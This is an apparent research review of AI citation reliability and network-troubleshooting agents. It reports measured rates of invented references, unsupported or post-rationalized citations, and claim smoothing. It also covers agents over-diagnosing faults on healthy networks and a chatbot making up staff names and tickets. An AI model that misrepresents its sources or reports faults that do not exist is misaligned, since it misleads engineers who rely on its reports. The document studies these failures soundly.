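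Asking a model the same question several times can help identify invented references when there is no catalogue to check them against. In Naser's test, 88.9% of the references a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Nobody seems to have tried this with manuals, and a model could well repeat the title of an old edition every time.

### What search changes

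Search has made a bigger and more consistent difference than newer models have. *MagTrace* (November 2026) describes a test on magnetic materials research that scored citations on whether the papers existed, met the test's conditions and supported the claim. The score was 0.425 without search, 0.812 with a single search and 0.867 for an agent that could search repeatedly. Without search, a quarter of the findings with a checkable citation had no cited title that led to a real paper.

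Assistants with search mostly cite pages they have just retrieved. According to figures in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), about 95% of the addresses ChatGPT cited came from its search results, as did all of DeepSeek's. The remaining addresses may be invented, or they may be real ones the model reproduced from its training data.

Rao and colleagues found that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 still invented references even with search. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the cited web addresses had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, but the rate for OpenAI's equivalent was only 3.5%. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

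The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking web addresses. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

Errors in the details of real papers are more persistent than invented references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) covers 641 references generated by mid-2025 models. Of these, 3% were invented and 64% had wrong details. ChatGPT's deep research agent invented none. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a paper's title and authors and asked for a full reference. With search on, 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The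 share rose to 78.3% when a program fetched the official record and the model revised its answer to match. A wrong year matters more in a reference to a standard than in one to a research paper, because it can send an engineer to an edition with a different limit.

Tay explains why specialised academic search tools almost never invent a paper. The software labels each paper it retrieves, the model cites those labels, and ordinary code rejects any label that does not match a retrieved paper. A vendor could do the same with its manuals. Where invented references have nearly disappeared, it is largely because of outside checks, so the low rate is a poor reason to remove those checks.

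Models are also getting better at checking references. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors on its own and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web, but only 40.8% of its warnings with search were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

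Lack of access to documents limited these agents as much as lack of ability did. GPT-5 detected only 52.8% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. When a real case was missing from the main free database, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged it as invented 65.9% of the time, and GPT-5 25.0% of the time. An agent checking clause numbers in standards it cannot open would have the same problem.

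### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers show how many invented references get past authors and editors. The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, produced the estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers based it on the rise in references that matched no database, and did not label individual references as invented. Until late 2022, a small and stable share of references had failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers treated that share as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

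*Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), reports an audit of almost 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. The audit covered the 97.1 million references in those papers that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main biomedical index. It flagged references individually and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

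The *Lancet* audit's method had a precision of 91% in a sample of 500 entries, but the team did not measure how many invented references it missed. It probably missed many, since Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the audit found in three years. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* team left out the 23% of references with no PubMed identifier, and a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own.

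Both audits show a steep rise, but neither gives a model's error rate. The published rate is roughly the share of references that come from models, multiplied by the share of those that are invented and the share of inventions that nobody removes. If models supply 2% of references and invent 20% of those, and authors catch half of the inventions, then 0.2% of published references are invented. If better models halve their invention rate to 10% but supply 8% of references, the published rate doubles to 0.4%. The *Lancet* team also names other possible causes of the rise, including changes in indexing and paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

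Penalties could lower the rate of invented references in published papers without any change in the models. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as an invented reference. After the ban, according to Tay, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. ICLR, a leading AI conference, ran an automated reference check in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed invented references, but *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that ICLR also reported a significant rate of false alarms. Journals have been slower to act. When the *Lancet* team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

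### A comparison that would settle the trend

Nobody appears to have published an audit of invented references to engineering standards, vendor manuals or configuration guides, or a test that compares the leading models of autumn 2026 on invented references with search on and off. The evidence for engineering therefore comes from research papers, court cases and software packages, and mostly from models that are no longer the best available.

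A useful test would put the same questions to successive models from each company, with search off and then on. The questions should concern documents for which a complete list exists, such as every manual that one vendor has issued, so that any title not on the list must be invented. They should cover old and current editions, and a person with access to the text should check clause and page numbers. The results should show refusals separately and give the rate of invention both per question and per reference. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate would take roughly 2,300 references from each model, and more if several came from the same answer.

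If the rate fell from one generation to the next with search off, and not because the models refused more often, the models themselves would be improving. If it fell only with search on, the improvement would come from the search and the software that checks the references, so engineers would need to keep both.

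## Whether a cited source supports the answer, and how that is measured

A citation makes an answer more trustworthy only if the cited document is real and supports the statement, and an existence check tests only whether it is real. Sceptics of citations argue that they are worth little until somebody compares the document with the statement, and that a real page on the right subject can make an error harder to spot, as page 58 of the Q40 guide would. Several research teams made this comparison on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. The share of citations that supported the statement ranged from about a quarter to almost 90%, partly because the tools differ and partly because the teams count differently.

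### Scoring the citations in one answer

To measure whether sources support an answer, most teams split it into statements, often one per sentence, and pair each statement with its cited sources. A person or a language model then reads the sources and checks whether they establish the statement. The results give two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support the statements they are attached to.

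Suppose an engineer asks how to use large frames between the Q40 and an older router, the R12. The assistant replies with five statements and six links, labeled A to F, and every link opens.

| Statement | Sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Under release 7, the Q40 accepts frames of up to 9,216 bytes | A: the page of limits for release 7. B: a page on power supplies | A does; B is irrelevant |
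| 2. Large frames are off until someone enables them | C: the page on enabling them | Yes |
| 3. The link to the R12 must use 9,000 bytes | D: the R12's limit of 9,000 bytes. E: the rule that both ends must use the lower limit | Only D and E together |
| 4. The change does not interrupt traffic | F: a page on frame sizes that does not mention interruptions | No |
| 5. The setting survives a restart | None | No |

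A link checker would give this answer 100%. The sources fully support statements 1, 2 and 3, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations (A, C, D and E) help to support a statement, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. F1, the same average that CiteVal uses, is

2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) = 63%

A stricter judge might test each source separately. D and E would then fail, because neither establishes statement 3 alone, and precision would be 2/6, or 33%. The model could also improve its scores without finding more evidence. Recall would rise to 75% if it left out statement 5, and precision would rise to 80% if it kept statement 4 but dropped link F. Neither score reflects the consequences of an error. Statement 4 counts no more than statement 2, even though it could lead an engineer to cut off a hospital in the middle of the day.

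### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the gap between how often cited links work and how often the linked pages support the answer. The researchers, who work for the accounting firm PwC, gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search. Software extracted each cited statement from the models' reports, fetched the linked page and checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. The team calls the last check "Fact Check", but it compares the statement only with the cited page, so it passes false statements that the page repeats and fails true ones that the page omits.

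| Models | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5 models) | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4 models) | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2 models) | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. Newer models were not reliably better. Support fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. The three open models often failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

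Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 between 2 and 150 tool calls (actions such as a web search). As the number allowed rose, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, an average drop of 42 percentage points, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as the material accumulates. An engineer who needs one limit from one manual may therefore be better off with an assistant that reads two pages than with one that reads a hundred.

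The method probably makes the rates look somewhat worse than they are. It checks each link separately, so sources like D and E can both fail even when together they support a statement. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not be meant for all of them.

A larger audit found a lower failure rate. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities on subjects from medicine and law to programming. They compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted the page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. The rate was lower in answers with many citations than in those with few (28% against 35%), so the number of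 citations alone can't explain the decline that Onweller and colleagues observed.

A claim can also have real support and still go too far. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to mean turning mixed or narrow evidence into a firm, general conclusion. For example, a manual might describe a change as harmless on a Q40 with two control cards, and the assistant might call it harmless on any Q40. In their test, one agent searched a report's sources for passages that supported a conclusion, and another for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, as did about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from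 Gemini Deep Research. Every system had a rate of at least 22% on each of the four sets of questions.

### Right answers with part of the evidence missing

When a source does not support a statement, the fault may lie in the answer or only in the citation. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) separate the two, using "citation failure" for cases in which the answer is right and the documents contain the evidence, but the model does not cite all of it. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004, so a reader needs both to check the answer.

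They tested 18 models on questions with known answers, giving them about 20 documents per question, of which only a few were relevant. They scored the citations only when the answer was correct. When a single document held the evidence, all but the smallest models cited it more than 95% of the time. When an answer depended on two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary evidence and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%. Most models cited the document containing the final answer more reliably than the documents needed for earlier steps. For statement 3, that would mean citing the page with the 9,000-byte figure but not the rule that makes it apply to the Q40.

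Tests on medical guidelines show a similar problem within single documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. When the researchers searched the sections that Opus 5 had read for better quotations, its share rose to 85.1%. Longer quotations might have supported many of these claims, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that very short citations lose context.

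Partial support was also the most common result in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. When a different language model judged the citations, 10.6% pointed to the wrong paper.

Some evidence is lost inside the tools, where one model may summarise pages for another that writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open research systems to the step that introduced them. Steps that handled one document at a time introduced errors in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the top-ranked system, the agent that assembled the final report made errors in 31% of sentences, mostly in citations rather than facts. Telling this agent to ignore uncited notes and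 giving it original extracts instead of summaries raised citation recall by 5%, so some of the problem lies in how developers connect the models.

### How reliable the judges are

Because 761,495 citations are too many to check by hand, most of these tests use a language model as the judge. Researchers compare the model's verdicts with people's on a small sample. Many report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparisons below include one from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which tried several language models as judges.

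| Test | Sample | Agreement of the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 200 items for each kind of verdict | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 claims with their quotations | 91.4% with one annotator, 88.6% with another |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 102 claims, one annotator | 80.4% to 90.2%, depending on the judge |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences, six possible labels | 76%, kappa 0.62 |
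| Onweller and colleagues | 50 to 100 verdicts, used to adjust the judge | Not reported |

People also disagree with each other. The annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.71 among themselves, which is not much higher than the judge's. However, these figures are averages, and automatic judges do worse on difficult material. Buchmann and Gurevych cite research in which the accuracy of automatic judges fell to about 50% in complex cases, and they designed their own test to avoid using one.

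*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could find a missing citation, which is a different task from judging whether a source supports a claim. The researchers took 130 extracts from computer science papers, removed one citation from each, and asked the agent to name the paper that the author had cited. The best agent was 68.1% accurate and people were 69.2% accurate, but an agent that found a different paper with equally good evidence would be marked wrong. With the model Kimi-K2, the same method found 59.7% of the missing papers in computer science but only 28.3% in biomedicine.

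The same study tested GPT-4o as a judge of citations. The model accepted only 16% to 17% of correct citations when given the cited paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. It accepted no incorrect citations, but small differences in terminology could lead it to reject correct ones. A judge might similarly fail to match "maximum transmission unit" with "largest frame".

A judge's mistakes distort high scores more than middling ones. Let s be the true share of supported statements, b the share of supported statements that the judge accepts, and a the share of unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

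measured share = b × s + a × (1 − s)

If the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of statement, b is 0.9 and a is 0.1. A tool with a true share of 60% would then score 58%, but one with a true share of 99% would score only 89%, and more than nine in ten of its reported failures would be false alarms. Judging errors therefore probably don't explain the low scores of current tools, unless the judges are much worse than the table suggests. But a judge with 90% accuracy could not show that a tool had become good enough for work where errors are dangerous, so people would have to read the sources themselves.

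### Real sources that are wrong or out of date

A support score does not measure whether the source is correct. An answer that accurately cites the out-of-date guide to the Q40 can score 100% for both precision and recall.

Seo and colleagues rated how well each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, and the rate nearly doubled for most models in fields such as health and finance. Models that represented their sources faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 took only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but distorted 42.3% of the pages it cited, while the Claude Haiku model took 30.1% from unsuitable sources but distorted only 12.3% of the pages.

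Engineers would need different ratings. Company pages made up 21.1% of the citations, and for a question about a switch, a company page could be a sales brochure or the manufacturer's own manual. A forum post could be the only public record of a firmware fault. Citation quality varied mostly between AI companies rather than between one company's models, and the researchers suspect the search systems are largely responsible. If so, a model could perform quite differently when it searches a company's own manuals instead of the web.

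### Citations for answers the model already had

A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization". The paper defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced the statement. For example, a model that learned the capital of Germany in training may write "Berlin" and cite a document that had no influence on the answer.

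An earlier experiment found post-rationalization in up to 57% of one model's citations, but it had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a control and a smaller model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger as evidence that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

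Between 9.1% and 14.8% of citations moved in this way on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% moved on a set based on other web pages. In one version of the test, the model cited up to 90% of the altered passages, but it had already cited all of them before the change. Three agents trained to give correct answers did no better than the model they came from. The experiment shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but it does not establish that the answers came from memory.

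Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answers came from. They changed a fact, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on memory instead of the passages would still give the old date. Six open models relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify. The rate depended on the change, and for one model it rose from 4.6% when a date moved by a few years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The four larger models added citations to at least 89% of the answers that came from memory.

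The models relied on memory most often for claims they could make without any documents. One model did so for 13.2% of these claims, but for only 2.9% of the others. An assistant may therefore be more likely to answer from memory instead of the manual when the router is a popular one. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the one family tested at several sizes, larger models generally relied on memory more.

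A standard automatic support checker did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. The checker seems to have been weak, because the altered passages in the experiment contradicted those answers and a competent checker should have detected that. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, which fits ordinary use but not this experiment. In about a quarter of the cases, the largest model gave both the date in the passage and the one from memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. An assistant that did this with a manual could alert an engineer to an out-of-date copy.

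An engineer who opens page 31 and reads 9,216 bytes has sufficient evidence, however the model arrived at the figure. But how the model arrived at it matters to an engineer who takes the citation as a sign that the model looked the figure up. Singha Roy and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The worst case is when an old document agrees with what the model learned in training. A model that learned the figure as 9,000 bytes may cite the release 5 guide because it contains that figure, and pass over the current guide.

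### What a test on technical manuals should add

Zhang and colleagues' medical test is a good template for a test based on manuals. Each question came from one section of a guideline, so the researchers knew where the evidence was, and software could check the quotations against the text. A test for engineers should also record which product, software release and clause each question concerns. The table lists answers that could pass an ordinary support test but should fail this one.

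| What to check | Answer that should fail |
|---|---|
| Product | Gives the limit for the Q45, with a correct citation to the Q45 guide |
| Software release | Gives 9,000 bytes, with a correct citation to the release 5 guide |
| Clause and conditions | Quotes a limit from a table but omits the note that lowers it for some ports |
| Completeness | Gives a correct procedure but omits the warning to divert traffic first |

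Citation recall cannot detect a missing warning, because it covers only the statements in the answer. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measures an answer against the facts it should include. A language model extracts these facts from reference documents and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for importance to the subject. The score is the share of facts the answer covers, with more weight on the important ones. For manuals, engineers could set some of the weights without a model, since manufacturers already label many hazards with "warning" or "caution".

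The test should also include scanned pages and diagrams. *MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave models long documents as images. On one collection, Gemini 3 Pro had a citation F1 of 87% when it received the images separately and 64% when the researchers combined 16 of them into one. Testers could also borrow Abbas and colleagues' method and change a limit in a copy of the manual. If an assistant still gave the old limit, then regardless of what it cited, it would be relying on memory.

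### Whether citations improve correctness

Good citations and correct answers do not always go together. In the tests with document images, one small model answered 51% of a set of questions correctly but had a citation F1 of only 18%. When another model reasoned before answering, its correctness rose from 55% to 62%, but its citation recall fell from 46% to 33%. Buchmann and Gurevych found that models that answered better also tended to cite better. This does not show that citing helped them answer, since stronger models may simply do both well.

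To find out whether citing sources makes a model's answers more accurate, researchers could have one model answer the same questions about manuals in three ways: without citations, with citations written along the way, and with citations added afterwards. The model should receive the same pages each time, because retrieval alone can improve answers. Specialists would mark the answers against the manufacturer's current documents, without seeing the citations, and count refusals separately. Adding citations afterwards can't make an answer more accurate unless the model may also revise it, so researchers should test that version both with and without revision. Around 900 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 80% to 85%.

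The same data would show whether supported statements are correct more often than unsupported ones. If they are, citations could be useful even without improving the answers, because software could withhold any statement whose source failed the check. If they are not, and answers with citations are no more accurate than those without, requiring citations would be justified only if engineers open and read the sources.

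## How accurate assistants are at network troubleshooting

An engineer can look up a switch's frame limit in a manual, but has to inspect the network itself to find out why calls from one town stopped connecting at nine this morning. Companies therefore connect assistants to live equipment as well as to documents, so the model can run a command and use the result to choose the next check. Whether this makes an assistant reliable enough for daily operations is disputed.

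Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* that BiAn, an assistant used by engineers at Alibaba Cloud, was 95.5% accurate at locating faulty devices across 357 incidents. They add that companies test such systems privately and publish no data, so outsiders can't tell how well BiAn would do on another network. Hè and Apostolaki (2026) argue in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* that a long diagnosis gives a model many chances to go wrong, and that one confident mistake can make every later step wrong. They would have the model translate a network's records into logical rules and leave the reasoning to a conventional program.

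### Two weeks on a working network

The most detailed public evidence from working equipment comes from the Tokyo exhibition. Nakamura and Eguchi's chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 and had tools to search documents (the year's design papers, an operating guide and the previous year's configurations for 166 devices), run commands on routers and switches, and read trouble tickets. In two weeks it gave the 105 engineers 4,007 replies. The engineers could mark a reply positive if it helped them or negative if it was faulty. They marked 389, and 68.1% of the marks were positive.

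Troubleshooting received lower ratings than other technical work. Of its 46 ratings, 58.7% were positive, compared with 77.0% for checking the state of equipment, 70.2% for explanations and 68.9% for work on configurations. With so few ratings, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 44% to 73%. The low score is plausible, though, because tracing a fault takes several steps, and the chatbot had trouble with requests that it needed to break into parts.

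The ratings also varied with the tools the chatbot used in a conversation. The last row of the table is the totals minus the published figures for each combination of tools.

| Tools used | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Document search only | 127 | 61.4% |
| Device access only | 109 | 73.4% |
| Document search and device access | 67 | 79.1% |
| None | 31 | 77% |

The difference between 61.4% and 79.1% does not show that device access raised the chatbot's score, because the model chose its tools according to the question, so the rows cover different questions. For example, "Is this link up?" calls for device access and is easy to answer, while a question about why the designers chose a certain layout calls for documents, which may not contain the answer. Treating the differences between rows as effects of the tools would also imply that the chatbot does nearly as well with no tools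 as with both. Nakamura and Eguchi did not set out to run a controlled comparison, which would put the same questions to the chatbot with and without each tool.

The engineers rated only 9.7% of the replies, and nobody knows how the rest would have scored. People may be more likely to rate an answer that delights or annoys them. Engineers may also find an answer helpful when it is wrong. Junior engineers gave 232 of the 389 ratings, and a beginner who asks how a protocol works may not notice a mistake in a clear explanation. Specialists from the equipment vendors were much harsher, with 43.8% of their 32 ratings positive. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute this to a lack of instruction, since the specialists received only slides about the chatbot and asked it for things it could not do. The specialists may also have been quicker to spot errors about their own products. Expertise alone does not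 explain the harshness, since 71.2% of the ratings from the senior staff who ran the network were positive.

The Tokyo chatbot ran 1,427 commands, and the devices rejected 213 of them (14.9%) for syntax errors, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. These are among the safest mistakes an assistant can make, because the device reports the error and doesn't run the command. The count excludes valid commands that answered the wrong question. It also excludes errors in what the chatbot wrote for people to use or believe, such as the configuration for the wrong operating system on the Cisco 8000 and the list of nonexistent tickets. In another such error, someone asked for the names of certain staff members, which were nowhere in the chatbot's documents, and it made them up.

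### Planting faults in a copy of a network

Researchers plant faults in an emulated network so that they know the right diagnosis, which user ratings can't establish. Wang and Cornacchia's team built a test platform called NIKA that can produce 640 incidents from 54 kinds of problem, including broken links, wrong settings, overloaded equipment and attacks. An agent receives more than 30 tools for inspecting the network and must decide whether anything is wrong, locate the fault and name the cause. The team tested three models on 150 incidents.

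| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Named the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems caused by overloaded resources. When symptoms were less direct, it tended to give a vague diagnosis such as "transient congestion", even when error counters indicated a deeper cause. As the networks grew from about 11 devices to about 101, the models detected faults just as often but became worse at locating and explaining them.

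Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, compared with 14.9% of the Tokyo chatbot's commands. NIKA's tools have fixed, documented inputs, whereas the Tokyo chatbot had to compose commands for each vendor from memory. GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Despite making so few tool errors, GPT-5 failed to name the cause in nearly half of the incidents.

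NIKA's detection score measures missed faults but not false alarms, because every incident in the test contains a fault. A program that always reported a fault would score 100%, higher than GPT-5.

Tests on faulty networks can catch some invented faults. Protogeros and colleagues, for example, have three language models compare each diagnosis with the list of planted faults and estimate what share of the reported faults is invented. This exposes an agent that finds a broken filter and also reports faults in two working routers. But these networks always contain a fault, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing is wrong.

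A test can also overstate accuracy if some of its networks are healthy and nobody notices. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on NetArena's routing task and found that the planted fault had broken no connections in about one in eight scenarios. The models' repair rates ranged from 18% to 77% with these scenarios included and from 7% to 73% with them excluded.

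### When nothing is wrong

People often report network faults that do not exist. A user's own laptop may be slow, or a brief problem may have passed before anyone looks. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested how agents deal with such reports. They wrote tickets for 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices, using NIKA's tools. In 80 scenarios the ticket described a real fault accurately. In 24 it blamed the wrong device, and in another 24 it gave the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the ticket reported a fault on a healthy network.

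The researchers tested three agents, each with the same 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE used the same model but also had a library of troubleshooting procedures for different families of fault. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result, ran on GPT-5. Each agent attempted every scenario three times. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the diagnoses from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for correctness and 30% for the explanation.

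The mean score was 0.93 with an accurate ticket, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause, so misleading tickets did little harm as long as there was a fault to find. A stopped program or a missing route leaves traces, and the agents followed those instead of the ticket. The mean fell to 0.82 when the network was healthy.

The drop came from *over-diagnosis*, which means reporting a fault in a healthy network. Among the runs that ended with an answer, Claude Code did this 11% of the time, ReAct 16% and SADE 24%. One ticket was about a gateway, the router through which an office reaches the rest of the network, that supposedly kept dropping out at random, but a computer in that office could reach the gateway without losing any data. According to Tseng and colleagues, agents typically ran the right checks and disproved the reported symptom, but then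 kept looking until they found some real but harmless condition and presented it as the cause. That condition could be a rule that stops two offices from reaching each other, and an engineer who "repaired" it would open a path that somebody had closed on purpose.

*SADE* (2026), which introduced the agent of the same name, reports a root-cause F1 of 0.77 on NIKA, against 0.55 for Claude Code and 0.40 for ReAct with GPT-5. But in FaulT-Bench's tests on healthy networks, SADE raised the most false alarms, apparently because its procedures led it to look for anomalies in more places. Five of the six FaulT-Bench researchers also helped build SADE, so they had no reason to exaggerate its faults.

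SADE also had the highest reasoning score on the healthy networks, 0.93 out of 1, which depends partly on whether the agent had observed what it claimed. An agent can therefore report a fault that doesn't exist and support it with real observations. This limits a remedy that Dötterl and Kuipers (2026) demonstrate for the equipment maker Adtran in *Preventing Data Hallucinations in Agentic AI for Optical Network Troubleshooting*. Their agent must insert a pointer to the exact log lines or time period instead of copying measurements into its answer. Ordinary software then fetches the data and shows it to the engineer, who sees a warning if the pointer leads nowhere. The design should stop an agent from inventing a spike in an error counter, although the paper gives no accuracy figures. It can't stop an agent from pointing to a real but harmless spike and calling it the cause.

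### How the ticket is worded

Tseng and colleagues rewrote the 72 false reports in five other styles without changing the networks. In the first, a confident amateur might write that the router port is obviously failing and give the gateway's address. The second removed the writer's certainty, and the third also removed the addresses and device names. In the last two, a novice suggested no cause and wrote either apologetically or in a demanding tone. The table shows how often each agent reported a fault when it gave an answer, and how often runs ended without an answer.

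| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| Amateur, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Amateur, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Amateur, unsure, no identifying details | 34% | 74% | 45% | 47% | 22% |
| Novice, apologetic | 32% | 20% | 39% | 31% | 11% |
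| Novice, demanding | 27% | 19% | 37% | 28% | 13% |

Hesitant writers misled agents more than confident but mistaken ones did. An agent can test the claim that a named port is failing, find it false and stop. When the writer reports only that "something" keeps cutting out, no single check can settle the question, so the agent keeps searching.

Claude Code was the best of the three with technical tickets and by far the worst with the vaguest ones. It ran out of turns in 49% of its runs with the vaguest tickets and reported a fault in 74% of the rest, so only about 13% of those runs ended with the correct answer that nothing was wrong. Runs without an answer made up 9% of all runs in the experiments but accounted for 23% of the cost.

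Without waiting for a better model, operators could have their help desks ask every caller for an address, a device name and the time of the problem before an agent sees the ticket. Removing those details raised over-diagnosis from 35% to 47%, so collecting them should help. But much of the over-diagnosis had already come from uncertainty about the cause, which is not the callers' fault.

The experiment was limited to small networks, and the researchers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain. A language model graded the diagnoses, but this should have little effect on the over-diagnosis results, because agents had to state separately whether they had found an anomaly. The high scores on accurate tickets may partly reflect the information in the tickets. A ReAct agent with GPT-5 scored 0.94 on them but named the cause in 55.3% of NIKA's incidents, where it received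 no user's report. The two tests also used different faults and scoring.

### Agents and experts on telecom faults

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, which NIKA and FaulT-Bench do not. Its 234 tasks are based on real maintenance cases from telecom networks. All but one of the researchers work for the equipment maker Huawei. Fifteen engineers, each with about 20 years' experience, wrote the tasks, and a task could enter the test only after other experts had solved it without seeing the answer. In 126 tasks the agent looks for the causes of a fault, and in the other 108 it reconstructs the route that traffic takes. An answer counts as correct only if it names every cause or every step of the route, with no extras.

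| Who answered | Causes of a fault | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |
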